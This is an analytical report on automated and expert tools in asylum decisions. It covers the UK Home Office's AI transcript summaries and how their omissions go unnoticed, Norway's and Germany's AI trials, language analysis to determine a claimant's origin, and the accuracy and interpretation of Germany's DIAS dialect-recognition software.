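These figures may soon be out of date. WIRED reported in October that the tools run on GPT-4 and that OpenAI will retire that model in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Open Rights Group names the later GPT-4o as the model, so it is unclear whether the retirement affects the Home Office. If it does, the department will have to switch to another model. The replacement will probably make fewer mistakes, but the department will need new checks to show this.

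### Whether caseworkers still read the transcript

Ministers defend the tool with two statements that seem to conflict. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026), then minister for border security and asylum, cited the saving of 23 minutes per transcript. In another answer a month later, Norris told MPs that caseworkers must read all the evidence in a case before deciding it. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes are time spent reviewing the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead.

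The objection is right about what the pilot measured, but both statements could still be true. A two-hour interview in which an interpreter repeats everything contains at most an hour of English, perhaps 8,000 words, which a fluent reader can read in about half an hour. Users of the tool spent an average of around 49 minutes on each transcript, enough time to read it once in full. The summary may have replaced a second reading or a search for something half-remembered, and pilot users did describe it as a refresher. But the Home Office did not report whether anyone skipped pages, and the average could be 49 minutes even if a few caseworkers skipped most of them.

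No existing check would catch caseworkers who read only the summary. According to Norris, quality assurance reviewers check whether the decision took account of every document. They can tell from a decision letter if it ignores a medical report, but it is much harder to tell whether the caseworker read the transcript or only the summary. Alsherif and Deen (2026) add in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that nothing requires caseworkers to verify the summary against the transcript. A caseworker who reads both may still not compare them, particularly if they read the summary first and expect the transcript to match it.

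Caseworkers also have reasons to take the shortcut. The Home Office raised their productivity targets in July 2025, and 84 per cent of those ICIBI surveyed that month thought senior managers cared most about the quantity of their work. Participants in the pilot, by contrast, knew their use of the tool was being studied. None of the 11 users the Home Office interviewed afterwards felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence because people seldom notice their own automation bias.

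The Home Office told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and cannot use the tools in isolation, and that the tools only help them find their way around interview records and policy information. It also said it monitors the tools regularly and has promised to publish new evaluations. A useful evaluation would record how long caseworkers have the transcript open with and without a summary, and whether those who spend the least time on it make more errors.

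So far the saving has not shown up in the national figures. According to an Open Rights Group analysis reported by the Electronic Immigration Network, the Home Office has made about 42 per cent fewer first decisions a month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29 per cent. The tool may not be the cause, since staffing and priorities change and a shorter queue leaves fewer cases to decide. But ministers can't yet point to faster decisions as a benefit that outweighs the errors.

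The borders inspectorate may look into these tools. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the WIRED article, the inspectorate had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for next year. The inspectorate would not confirm which topics it was considering. The report on its last inspection had one paragraph on AI in asylum casework, and the fieldwork ended before most caseworkers had the summary tool.

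### Why omissions are harder to notice than false statements

Suppose a woman tells her interviewer that a militia held her for two days, took her phone and money, and let her go when her uncle paid. In answer 63 of 140, she mentions that a guard asked which church she went to. The summary reads, "An armed group detained the claimant for two days, robbed her and released her after a payment by her uncle." This is accurate, but it describes a robbery with no link to any of the five Convention reasons. It omits the guard's question, which points to religion, one of those reasons, and so could make her a refugee.

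If the summary had said three days, the caseworker could have looked for the number in the transcript and found the mistake. To notice that answer 63 is missing, the caseworker has to read the entire transcript and recognise unprompted that the guard's question matters. References to the transcript would make it faster to check the statements in the summary, but would not help the caseworker notice the omission, because nothing in the summary would refer to answer 63.

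In July 2026 a British judge accused the Home Office of relying on an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused a Moroccan woman and her child. A false statement of this kind can come to light because anyone can search for a document that a refusal letter cites and find that it doesn't exist. WIRED, which reported the case, did not say whether either of the Home Office's two tools had produced the document.

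Leaving a few words out of a summary can also create a material error, so that the caseworker sees an inconsistency the claimant never produced. If a claimant's written statement says May and she tells the interviewer "I think it was June, or maybe a bit before", a summary will probably say "in June". The transcript is consistent with her written statement, but the summary isn't. People also correct themselves in long interviews, and a summary may keep the first version and lose the correction. Interpreters sometimes add that a word has two meanings, and summaries tend to drop such asides.

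An omission can also help a claimant. If a summary leaves out an answer that contradicts the rest of the account, a weak claim looks stronger. Even a department worried only about granting asylum too easily would therefore have reason to measure omissions.

Measuring them takes two scores. The first is the share of the summary's statements that the transcript supports, and the second is the share of the transcript's important facts that appear in the summary. The example summary above gets full marks on the first but leaves out facts that are important to the claim. The Home Office's form has rough versions of both scores, called consistency and relevance, but only poor consistency is enough on its own to fail a summary. Reviewers also need to list the important facts before they read the summary, because otherwise they are likely to assume that it includes the right ones.

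The claimant is the person most likely to spot a gap in the summary, but does not see it. Turley wrote in August that the Home Office does not specifically tell claimants when it has used AI on their claims. Lawyers commissioned by Open Rights Group in March 2026 concluded that the tools are likely to be unlawful, partly for this reason.

### Drafting the facts in Norway and searching interviews in Germany

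Norway's immigration appeals board, UNE, is testing Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a general-purpose assistant, for drafting the background sections of decisions. UNE announced the trial on 4 May 2026, according to the EUAA's *UNE pilots ‘The AI Lab’ project to explore responsible AI* (2026). Up to 20 experienced case officers may upload case documents for the assistant to use. The trial includes asylum cases from Ukraine and the Middle East, along with family, work, study, expulsion and citizenship cases. The board is also developing a document translation service.

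The board does not allow the assistant to help apply the law to the facts. This limit is sensible, but selecting facts is hard to separate from applying the law, because the selection partly determines which legal arguments the case will support. If a draft left out the guard's question about church, the section on persecution might never discuss religion.

The Norwegian text goes into the decision itself, where the claimant or a lawyer can see what is missing. British claimants cannot do this with a summary that stays inside the Home Office. But Norwegian claimants see the text only after a first refusal and an appeal. UNE plans to reassess the risks after the trial before it considers wider use.

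Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) uses AI to search interview records for passages that may concern national security. German law obliges the office to pass such information to the domestic intelligence service. Left-wing MPs described the system in the preamble to a parliamentary question, printed with the government's reply of November 2023 in the Bundestag's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*. They said it was meant to help caseworkers recognise relevant passages and so make reporting quicker and easier.

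A search tool like this can miss a passage or flag the wrong one, and asylum interviews contain many passages that look suspicious out of context. People who fled a militia talk about that militia at length, and some of them cooked for it or carried its supplies at gunpoint. Language errors can matter here too, because the software may flag a witness as a fighter if "they guarded the road" has become "we guarded the road" in the German record.

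The BAMF sent 1,219 reports to the domestic intelligence service in 2022 and 2,125 in 2025, according to the government's answer in the Bundestag's *Zusammenarbeit des Bundesamts für Migration und Flüchtlinge mit Geheimdiensten* (2026). Over the last two of those years, the number of routine security checks on foreigners fell from 312,430 to 258,500, so a larger caseload probably doesn't explain the rise. The government took the figures from a reporting system at the BAMF and did not say how many of the reports began with a passage the AI had found. It also doesn't count how many of the people reported turned out to interest the intelligence service. Without that count, it is impossible to tell whether the 900 additional reports a year reflect better detection or more false alarms.

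## Testing a claimant's origin by expert language analysis

Officials also use language analysis for the determination of origin (LADO) as evidence of where a claimant comes from. An expert examines a recording of the claimant's speech and judges whether it fits the place they say they are from. According to Wilson's *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO)* (2016), Sweden's immigration authority introduced the method in 1993, when asylum applications were rising across western Europe and officials suspected that some people were naming the wrong country. A claimant's origin can almost settle the claim. Britain granted protection to 86 per cent of Syrian applicants in the year to March 2017, so for many people who said they were Syrian, the main question was whether that was true.

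### From the recording to the report

Eight of the 31 countries covered by the EUAA's *Study on Language Assessment for Determination of Origin* (2022) had a language analysis procedure: Austria, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Romania, Sweden and Switzerland. Belgium, Ireland and Malta had given theirs up, mainly because of the cost. Some authorities ordered an analysis for 10 to 30 per cent of applications and others for only 1 or 2 per cent. The linguist Matras learned through a freedom of information request that Britain, which the study didn't cover, bought 4,760 reports between 2014 and 2017 for about £1.2 million, or roughly £250 each (*Duly verified?*, 2018).

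Caseworkers usually order an analysis when a claimant has no reliable papers or when the account makes them doubt the stated origin. In Sweden, claimants can also ask for one to support their case. Some authorities start with a quick check, called an indication, and pay for a full report only if the check doesn't confirm the claim. None of the eight countries lets a caseworker identify the country of origin from language analysis alone.

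The Netherlands and Switzerland have their own language units, but most governments hire companies. Two of the largest, Sprakab and Verified, are Swedish. Their interviewers talk to the claimant remotely for around 20 minutes about home, family, work, food and festivals, and avoid the reasons for the asylum claim. Matras (2025), who has examined about 500 reports, many for claimants' appeals, points out in *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO)* that such questions often produce one-word answers. A list of local dishes gives an analyst plenty of evidence about pronunciation but hardly any verbs to examine.

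The interviewer's instructions can also mislead the claimant. Verified's interviewer spoke for about five minutes in Kurmanji, the most widely spoken Kurdish variety, with a 17-year-old from Qamishli in northern Syria. He then told the boy to continue in his "mother tongue", using a Kurdish phrase that literally means "the language of your mother". The boy said that his mother came from Iraq and had spoken Sorani, another Kurdish variety, to him. The interviewer refused to guide him, so he continued in Sorani. The company reported that the boy could not speak Kurmanji and that his speech was certainly inconsistent with the claimed community.

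The report covers sounds, grammar and vocabulary, with examples from the recording. In Arabic, an analyst may look at the word for "not" before an adjective, which is *mu* in Syria and *mish* in Egypt, or at the stress in the word for "school", which falls on the first syllable in Syria and the second in Egypt. In Verified's reports, a native speaker, called the analyst, usually conducts the interview and comments on the linguistic forms. A second employee, called the linguist, writes the report. The report ends with a verdict on a seven-point scale, from high certainty that the speech is consistent with a community to high certainty that it is inconsistent.

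### What speech can show

Critics of language analysis mostly accept its premise that people learn to talk from those around them and keep traces of that speech for life. They object to inferring a person's nationality from how they speak.

Nationality is a legal status that people usually get from their parents or place of birth, and it has no necessary connection with language. In the Language and National Origin Group's *Guidelines for the Use of Language Analysis* (2004), 19 linguists advised governments that language analysis can sometimes show where a person was socialised, meaning where they learned to be a member of a local society, but can't reliably show their nationality. For example, a Syrian citizen who grew up in Cairo may sound Egyptian but still be in danger if Britain sends him to Syria.

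Dialects also cross borders. The group's examples are Armenians, who speak the same standard language in Armenia and Azerbaijan, and the Hazara people of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The group wrote that where no known feature distinguishes speech on the two sides of a border, the analyst should be ready to conclude that linguistic evidence cannot help. Asylum authorities also told the EU agency's researchers that they had difficulty with border regions.

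Claimants have often lived in several places before the recording. Matras studied 50 reports by the company Verified on people who said they were from Syria, 25 of them Arabic speakers. At least five of the Arabic speakers said they had left Syria at 14 or younger and then lived in Egypt for several years. One, who had left at 13, mixed Syrian and Egyptian forms, as one would expect, and Verified concluded that he was more likely to be Egyptian.

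People also adjust their speech to the person they are talking to and to the formality of the situation. In a Dutch interview that the linguist Chris Corcoran analysed in 2004, a man who said he was from Sierra Leone pronounced certain words differently depending on whether the translator had just said them. The Arabic word for "year" is *sine* in Syria but *sana* both in Egypt and in the formal Arabic taught in schools, so a Syrian trying to speak formally to an official may use a form that looks Egyptian.

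If this is right, an official cannot conclude that someone isn't Syrian just because they don't sound Syrian. But speech can still cast doubt on a claimant's account. Someone who says he has never left Aleppo or had any contact with Egyptians, yet keeps using a sound typical of Cairo, needs to explain why. Matras found distinctively Egyptian forms in 11 of the 25 Arabic recordings, and he accepts that some claimants imitate a dialect. He suggests looking for several signs together, such as the Syrian word for "not" in a sentence where Syrians would never use it, or an invented form that mixes two dialects. The analyst would then have to show why imitation is a better explanation than nerves or a complicated childhood.

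The objection is stronger the closer together the two places are. Mistaking Ghana for Sierra Leone should be much easier to detect than mistaking a village for one across the river.

### How often analysts are right

Accuracy is hard to measure because usually nobody finds out where a refused claimant really came from. The oldest figures are from Sweden, where the migration authority and Eqvator, a company that grew out of the authority's language section, followed up people deported to the country named in the analysis. They counted the analysis as correct if that country let the person in. By this measure, analysts were right in 78 of 90 cases in 1996 and 40 of 49 in 1998. A further check in 1999, on speakers of African varieties of English, gave 40 out of 45. These rates of 82 to 89 per cent are weak evidence, because a border official may admit someone who isn't a citizen and Eqvator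 was helping to evaluate its own work.

Diana Eades and four other linguists (2003) read 58 decisions of Australia's refugee tribunal from 2000 to 2002, all involving a language analysis by an overseas company. The analysis contradicted the claimant in 48 cases, and the tribunal granted asylum in 35 of those anyway. Fourteen of the 58 claimants obtained a second opinion, and ten of them won.

Eades and colleagues also found poor analysis. The tribunal decisions mentioned the International Phonetic Alphabet, the standard notation for sounds, in only two cases. In another case, the company seemed to have concluded from four words that a claimant was from Pakistan. Wilson looked up that decision and found the company had given other reasons, though with few examples. The study by Eades and colleagues is good evidence that tribunal members often gave the reports little weight. It cannot show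 how many reports were wrong, because the tribunal had other evidence and could itself be mistaken. Eades and colleagues nevertheless urged the Australian government to stop using the method.

In 2007 the Dutch parliament granted an amnesty that let a group of refused claimants stay. Some of them then gave their real identities, which gave researchers better evidence of their origins. The immigration service could compare these identities with 124 of its old language analyses. In eight of these cases, the claimant's side had also commissioned a report from its own expert. *The role of linguists and native speakers in language analysis* (Cambier-Langeveld, 2010) compared the two reports in each of the eight.

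| Claimed origin | Origin given after the amnesty | Immigration service's report | Claimant's expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | Nigeria | Nigeria | Plausibly Sudan |
| Sierra Leone | Ghana | Not Sierra Leone | Not Sierra Leone |
| Azerbaijan (Karabakh) | Armenia | Armenia | Impossible to tell |
| Azerbaijan (Karabakh) | Armenia | Armenia | Impossible to tell |
| Sierra Leone | Nigeria | Nigeria | Probably Sierra Leone |
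| Sierra Leone | Nigeria | Possibly Nigeria | Probably Sierra Leone |
| Saudi Arabia | Jordan | Iraq | Possibly Saudi Arabia |
| Azerbaijan (near Karabakh) | Armenia | Armenia | Almost certainly the Karabakh area |

In the immigration service's reports, trained native speakers working under a linguist's supervision rejected every false claim and named the right country in six cases. Of the claimants' experts, five supported a false claim, two said they couldn't tell, and one, the only native speaker among them, rejected the claim. Cambier-Langeveld, who worked for the service, concluded that an analysis needs both a linguist and someone with native competence.

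The perfect score is weak evidence of the service's accuracy. Claimants order a second report only after a negative first one, and all eight of these claimants turned out to have given a false origin, so the service was bound to be right every time. A unit that rejected everyone would also have scored eight out of eight. Verrips, in *LADO and the pressure to draw strong conclusions* (2011), similarly objected that the sample contained no truthful claimants.

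The eight cases are more informative about the claimants' experts, who had a real chance to reject the claims and mostly didn't. Fraser (2011) replied to Cambier-Langeveld that these experts lacked the qualifications that the 2004 Guidelines require. One was a professor of Armenian studies. Cambier-Langeveld answered that all of them had trained in linguistics, and that one had played a leading part in writing the Guidelines. The three Armenian cases are also awkward for the Guidelines, which used Armenians as an example of people whose speech might not reveal which country they grew up in. The Dutch analysts named the right country each time. They may have recognised local features that the Guidelines' authors didn't know of, though three cases are too few to rule out luck.

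Only one of these tests used speakers whose origin was known from the start. Foulkes and Wilson (2011) played the voices of five speakers from Ghana and two from Nigeria to 42 listeners and asked whether each speaker was using Ghanaian English. When "unsure" answers are excluded, Ghanaians without linguistic training were right 86 per cent of the time, academic phoneticians 81 per cent, British linguistics students 68 per cent and professional language analysts 55 per cent.

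The professionals did poorly, but they had only short clips, no native speaker to consult and no specialist knowledge of the variety. Because most of the voices were Ghanaian, a listener who answered "Ghanaian" every time would have scored 71 per cent, more than the students or the professionals. All four groups were more likely to accept a Nigerian as Ghanaian than to reject a Ghanaian, though the test included only two Nigerian voices. In an asylum case, this type of error would favour a false claimant.

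The listeners' confidence was not significantly related to their accuracy. The Ghanaians were the most likely to be highly confident, which matters if a caseworker gives more weight to an emphatic report. The groups also struggled with different voices. The Ghanaians were wrong about one voice 44 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the phoneticians, but on another voice the Ghanaians were wrong 11 per cent of the time and the phoneticians 40 per cent. If that pattern holds more widely, a native speaker and a linguist working together would catch some of each other's mistakes.

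In the 2016 thesis, Wilson designed a test of the agencies themselves and proposed it to five of them, but had to abandon it for lack of cooperation. Wilson knew of no independent published evaluation of the agencies' ordinary work at that time. The figure that matters most to truthful claimants, how often an agency's normal procedure rejects them, was therefore missing.

### Who is qualified to judge

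The 2004 Guidelines say that only qualified linguists with up-to-date expertise in the language concerned and neighbouring languages should make these judgments. They argue that speaking a language well is different from being able to analyse it, just as a good tennis player may know nothing about muscles and joints. A native speaker may believe that people in a certain town "should" use a form that young people there stopped using a generation ago.

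Defenders of using native speakers as analysts reply that native speakers notice things linguists have never written down. Published descriptions of many dialects are old, incomplete or missing, and few linguists can speak and analyse them. In 2009 the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics, whose members analyse voices for courts, accepted a role for educated native speakers working under a linguist's guidance. It also stressed the contribution of linguists with deep research knowledge of the language.

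Wilson adds that 11 of the 19 signatories of the Guidelines had no documented direct experience of language analysis when they signed. Two worked for De Taalstudio, a Dutch firm that specialised in second opinions, and none came from the Dutch government's unit or the Swedish companies. Their advice may still be right, but their backgrounds may explain why they left out the combination of linguist and native speaker that several agencies were already using.

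The two sides have since moved closer on native speakers. Matras, a leading critic of the companies, employed native speakers with postgraduate training in the dialects of their own languages. His complaint is about the linguists who supervise the companies' native-speaker analysts. Fourteen people wrote the 50 reports he studied for his 2018 article. None knew Arabic or Kurdish, and only one had specialised in phonetics. The analysts were mostly graduates in other subjects, and often the same Syrian assessed both Arabic and Kurmanji speakers from all over the country. The supervising linguist therefore had no independent way to check an analyst's judgement of a dialect that wasn't the analyst's own.

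Cost explains much of this. A specialist in Syrian Kurdish is harder to find than a graduate who grew up speaking it, and the companies work to short deadlines for low fees. In 2020 the British borders inspectorate recommended a minimum standard, including academic training in the language being analysed and access to the samples used for comparison. Five years later, however, Matras saw no sign that governments were prepared to pay for more thorough reports.

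### The two-hypothesis format

Verified's reports assess each recording against two hypotheses. The first is that the speaker belongs to the community they claim, and the second is that they belong to a different one. For Syrians, the second community was nearly always Cairo for Arabic speakers and south-eastern Kurmanji for Kurdish speakers. The Home Office takes south-eastern Kurmanji to mean Iraq. One analyst comments on each hypothesis, and the report then describes how well the speech fits each.

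There is a good argument for comparing two hypotheses, and forensic scientists use it for fingerprints and voices. A feature that fits the claimed origin supports it only if the feature would be less likely under some other origin. The weight of a piece of evidence is a ratio:

weight = (probability of the feature if the claim is true) ÷ (probability of the feature if the alternative is true)

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 supports the alternative, and a ratio near 1 means the feature is nearly useless.

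Verified's treatment of one Kurdish sound shows how language analysis can go wrong. Some speakers say *xwarin* for "food" and others say *xarin*. The company treated the simpler *x* as a sign that a speaker came from Iraq, citing a publication whose evidence came from one speaker from Turkey. In the dialect database he had built at Manchester, Matras found *xarin* in four of the eight Syrian places he lists and two of the five Iraqi places. The form is thus 1.25 times as common in the Syrian places, which on these small numbers is very slight evidence for Syria. In one recording, Verified's own interviewer, from Kobani in Syria, used both pronunciations in the same sentence.

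His list doesn't settle the matter for every Syrian, though. The claimant in that recording said he was from Al-Hasaka, a province in the north-east. The database has *xwarin* for two places there, Qamishli and Derik, as Verified would have predicted. One word from one sample in each place proves little, but it shows that the answer depends on whether the analyst compares Iraq with the whole of Syria or with the part the claimant says he is from.

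Matras mainly objects to comparing the claimed origin with only one fixed alternative. The Arabic word *mish* is common in Egypt, but also in North Africa and the southern Levant. A Palestinian who claimed to be Syrian would use it, and a report that considered only Syria and Egypt would make him look Egyptian. Matras instead lists every region where each form occurs, then looks for places where all the speaker's forms occur together. *Mish* alone leaves several countries open, however often the speaker uses it. If the same speaker also pronounces the letter *jim* as a hard *g*, the combination points to Egypt.

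He also found it hard to follow how the companies got from examples to verdicts. In one case, Verified's lists marked 13 of 23 features (57 per cent) as consistent with the claimed Syrian dialect and 10 of 17 (59 per cent) as consistent with the alternative. Its verdicts were "most likely inconsistent" for the claimed dialect and "most likely consistent" for the alternative. The gap is wider for individual examples, with 24 of 45 consistent with the claimed dialect and 24 of 35 with the alternative. But some features appear in only one of the lists, and the company doesn't explain how it weighs them, so a claimant can't tell what to challenge.

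Hoskin, Cambier-Langeveld and Foulkes (2020), in *Improving objectivity, balance and forensic fitness in LAAP*, replied that a language analyst has essentially the same duty as an expert in a criminal trial. Verified welcomed their article in a statement, *Language analysis still under strain*, which quotes three of their objections to Matras's approach. First, he in effect tests the evidence against a single hypothesis, which invites bias. Second, he builds that hypothesis from the claimant's own story, which may be false, and nobody can measure the effect of, say, two years among Egyptians. Third, the claimant has the burden of proof, so the analyst shouldn't fill gaps in their favour. Hoskin et al. also criticised the Manchester database for having at most two or three speakers from any one place and for including recordings made in Britain. Matras concedes some of this, but answers that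 Verified relies on one person's memory for an entire country.

Both sides had a professional interest in the dispute. Matras ran a service that wrote reports for appeals, Hoskin had written about Verified's methods as an insider, and Cambier-Langeveld had worked for the Dutch immigration service. Matras's sample is also biased, since all 50 reports were negative and all 50 claimants had appealed. It provides examples of bad reports but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

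Hoskin and colleagues are right that an analyst needs an alternative to compare with, but it needn't be the same alternative for every Syrian. They are also right that an analyst can't verify a claimant's travels. But leaving the travels out assumes that they had no effect, which nobody can verify either. To avoid relying on either assumption, an analyst can conclude that the speech fits if the claimant lived in Egypt from the age of 13, and doesn't fit if he never left Syria. The caseworker can then look for evidence that he lived in Egypt, which officials are better equipped to do. The burden of proof is also a matter for the caseworker or judge. If the analyst adjusts the strength of the linguistic evidence to account for it, the burden is applied to the claimant twice.

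### A Kurdish speaker from the border

One case Matras worked on combined nearly every difficulty. A young man who spoke Kurmanji said he was from a Syrian village two kilometres from the Iraqi border. The dialects on either side of the border are very similar. He said that after the civil war began, when he was eight, his family moved to a refugee camp in Iraq, and that he later worked in Iraq, tried to return to Syria, and then came to Britain.

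Sprakab reported that his speech had features of the Kurmanji of northern Iraq and that he was unlikely to be Syrian because it showed no clear Arabic influence. The company didn't consider his years in Iraq. The report's author knew neither Kurdish nor Arabic, and the native speaker, who was from Armenia, had never been to Syria. *Identifying the asylum speaker* (Maryns, 2004) examines a case in which Belgian analysts made a similar mistake about a Kurdish speaker who had moved from Turkey to Iraq.

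Matras's analysis found a mixture of Syrian and Iraqi features. For "my mother" the man used *diya min*, which is more likely in Syria than the Iraqi *deyka min*. For "here" he used *vêrê*, which fits Iraq better. He switched between two forms of "she said", one recorded in each country. He also used several Arabic words, including those for "animals" and "political party". These contradict Sprakab's claim that Arabic had left no trace, but they are weak evidence that he came from Syria, because Iraqis use the same Arabic words.

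Some invented numbers show how much depends on the years in Iraq. Suppose that 80 per cent of people who have always lived in Syrian border villages say *diya min* and 20 per cent say *vêrê*. Among people from the Iraqi side, the figures are 30 and 80 per cent. Among Syrians who moved to Iraq as children, they are 60 and 70 per cent. If the two words are independent, the weight of hearing both is:

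- lifelong Syrian villager against Iraqi: (0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.67
- Syrian who moved at eight against Iraqi: (0.6 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8) = 1.75

The same two words count against the claimant if the analyst ignores the move and in his favour if the analyst includes it. Neither figure is far from 1, so a careful analyst would call the evidence weak either way. More words would help only if they differed between the two sides of the border and somebody had recorded enough local speakers to show the difference.

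A careful report could say that he is a native speaker of Kurmanji from the region where Syria and Iraq meet, and that his speech contains forms typical of both countries, as one would expect from the life he describes. If the comparison samples support it, the report could add that the recording doesn't fit a person who has spent his whole life in, say, Kobani.

The tribunal accepted that his speech matched his life history, which is the most that the linguistic evidence could show. The report could not establish that he is a Syrian citizen, that he was born two kilometres west of the border rather than two kilometres east, or how old he was when he left. It also could not rule out that he was born in Iraq and picked up Syrian forms from his parents or from neighbours in the camp.

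To find out more, a caseworker would need other evidence, such as the camp's registration records or his parents' papers. Asking him about the village would be a poor substitute, because a man who left at eight may not know the name of the nearest town's main street or who was mayor.

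## Testing a claimant's origin by automatic dialect recognition

An expert language analysis has cost Britain about £250, and it requires a specialist who may be hard to find. DIAS, the dialect recognition system that Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used since 2017, takes a few minutes and needs no linguist. In June 2026, Germany was still the only country using such a system in asylum cases, according to Juliane Beck's critical legal analysis of DIAS, *Where Are You Really From?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

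The BAMF had a poor reputation when it introduced the software. In 2017, claimants challenged 73.4 per cent of its refusals in court and won 22 per cent of those cases, according to *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025). The sociologist Stephan Scheel told Mrkaja that technology was supposed to fix this and make everything look high-tech. Manzotti's *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers' country of origin* also mentions the scandal over Franco A., a German far-right extremist who had obtained protection by pretending to be Syrian.

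### From the telephone to the file

The BAMF tests claimants over 14 who have no valid passport or whose papers look forged, if they say they speak a language that DIAS covers. DIAS now covers five kinds of Arabic (Iraqi, Levantine, Egyptian, Gulf and Maghrebi, the Arabic of north-west Africa), Dari, and Farsi, the Persian of Iran. The BAMF normally runs the test when the claimant files the application, before the interview about the claim.

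BAMF's *Sprach- und Dialekterkennung DIAS Release 3.1* (2022), a staff tutorial, describes the procedure. An employee enters the claimant's file number and an office telephone extension. The system calls that telephone and plays an announcement, and after a signal the employee hands over the receiver. An interpreter passes on the instructions. The claimant then describes a picture in their mother tongue for two to three minutes, as fluently and in as much detail as possible. The employee presses the hash key to stop the recording and waits for the result.

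The software also checks the quality of the recording. If there is too little speech or too much noise, a dark red warning appears and the employee should record again. Otherwise, one click sends the report to the claimant's electronic file. These checks detect poor recordings, but they don't detect when a claimant's dialect is missing from the software's list of dialects.

The sample is also shorter than the roughly 20 minutes of speech that expert analysts get. A claimant who describes a picture over the telephone for two minutes says perhaps 250 words, and a nervous claimant may well choose formal Arabic instead of dialect.

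DIAS runs on Nuance Speech Suite, commercial software that the BAMF licenses. According to Beck, the software measures how often each speech sound occurs, analyses sentence structure, and condenses the sound of the whole recording into a list of numbers, called an i-vector, that it can compare with those of other recordings. It compares the claimant's speech with stored models, which are statistical summaries of recordings whose dialect is supposed to be known.

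Most of those recordings come from the Linguistic Data Consortium, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania that collects speech and text for research. A small part came from Clickworker, a company that pays people for short online tasks, and the BAMF added anonymised samples of its own for Arabic. *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, the German federal government's answer to a parliamentary question in August 2022, lists 6,680 recordings of Levantine Arabic and between 1,158 and 1,968 for each of the other four Arabic dialects. Pashto had 5,404, Farsi 1,759 and Dari only 614. The software also has models of 19 other languages, including Turkish and Japanese, which help it recognise speech in languages it is not meant to identify. The BAMF planned a Kurdish model in 2022, but Kurdish is not on the current list.

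The BAMF told Beck that trained linguists regularly check the recordings and their labels. The last proper check was in 2023, and the office has bought no new recordings from outside. Beck worries that the data are going out of date because language changes. But three years is a short time for a dialect to change, and a mislabelled recording does more harm than an old one.

The BAMF added Pashto, Dari and Farsi to its dialect recognition software, DIAS, in July 2022. In April 2023 it stopped testing people whose first language is Pashto, explaining that it wanted to process the large number of Afghan cases faster. This puzzled the Left party MPs whose questions led to the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz der Dialekterkennungssoftware DIAS im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2026), because the government has also said that DIAS makes caseworkers' jobs easier.

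### What the percentages mean

A report might give 85 per cent for Gulf Arabic, 10 per cent for Levantine and 5 per cent for Maghrebi. These figures only compare the listed dialects with each other, but a caseworker could easily misread the 85 per cent as the chance that the claimant comes from the Gulf.

Dialect recognition software usually scores how well a recording fits each dialect model, then divides each score by the total so that the results add up to 100 per cent. Suppose a man from Cairo scores 50 for Egyptian, 10 for Levantine and 2.5 for Gulf Arabic. Dividing by the total of 62.5 gives 80, 16 and 4 per cent. A man from Khartoum speaks Sudanese Arabic, which has no model, so he fits all three badly and scores 2, 0.4 and 0.1. Dividing by 2.5 gives the same percentages. The two reports are identical, even though the second man's speech fits the Egyptian model poorly.

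The government told the Bundestag in 2023 that DIAS can also report "other dialect" or "other language". This avoids some of these errors, and helps most when the speech is very different from everything on the list. When a dialect resembles a listed one, the developers have to choose a cut-off, and one strict enough to exclude every Sudanese speaker would also exclude some Egyptians. "Other dialect" is the right result for a truthful Sudanese claimant, but the caseworker will only see that it supports his claim if they know that Sudanese Arabic isn't on the list.

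The Arabic labels also cover regions, not countries. Levantine Arabic is spoken in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories, so if the software correctly recognises the dialect of a Jordanian who claims to be Syrian, its report will support his claim. A truthful Syrian from Deir ez-Zor, in the east, may speak an Arabic closer to Iraq's, and a correct result may count against him.

Mixed speech also makes the results hard to interpret. DIAS might give 55 per cent Levantine and 40 per cent Egyptian for a claimant who left Syria at 13 and grew up in Egypt, and the same figures for someone who has always lived in Damascus but is speaking on a bad telephone line. A human analyst can make the conclusion depend on whether the claimant moved to Egypt, but the percentages don't show the caseworker that this needs checking.

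### The official figures

The BAMF measures its software by the recognition rate, the share of test samples that the software labels correctly. For Arabic, the rate was around 80 per cent from 2017 to 2020. It rose to about 85 per cent after the BAMF first retrained the models in 2021, and the government put it at about 87 per cent in November 2023. In August 2022 the rate was 73 per cent for Dari and Farsi and 78 per cent for Pashto. More recently the BAMF told Beck that the rate was "up to 85%", which is lower than the 2023 figure and gives only a maximum.

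The government was asked for error rates by dialect and replied that there was no error rate, because a DIAS result is only a hint. In tests, 13 per cent of the Arabic samples got the wrong label. The Nuremberg university of applied sciences evaluated the system in 2024, but by June 2026 the results were unpublished and had no publication date.

The number of tests has fallen sharply since 2023, according to the Bundesregierung's answer of November 2026.

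| Year | DIAS tests | First asylum applications | Tests per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 28,595 | 217,774 | 13.1 |
| 2023 | 43,231 | 329,120 | 13.1 |
| 2024 | 5,376 | 229,751 | 2.3 |
| 2025 | 2,942 | 113,236 | 2.6 |
| 2026, to October | 2,983 | 56,942 | 5.2 |

The government had earlier reported 29,632 tests for 2022 and 22,947 for the first half of 2023. Its totals can change when a file is later updated, for example because a claimant hands in a passport.

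Whether a claimant is tested has also come to depend on the office. In 2024, five branches (Heidelberg, Schwerin, Braunschweig, Halberstadt and Leipzig) carried out 86 per cent of all tests. Giessen's share fell from 7.6 per cent in 2023 to 0.2 per cent in 2024. Two Syrians without passports could therefore have had quite different evidence in their files because of where they applied.

DIAS cost about €4 million between 2017 and August 2022. In 2021 that came to roughly €55 a test. If the yearly cost has stayed the same, each test in 2025 cost about €280, which is close to what Britain paid for a report by a human expert.

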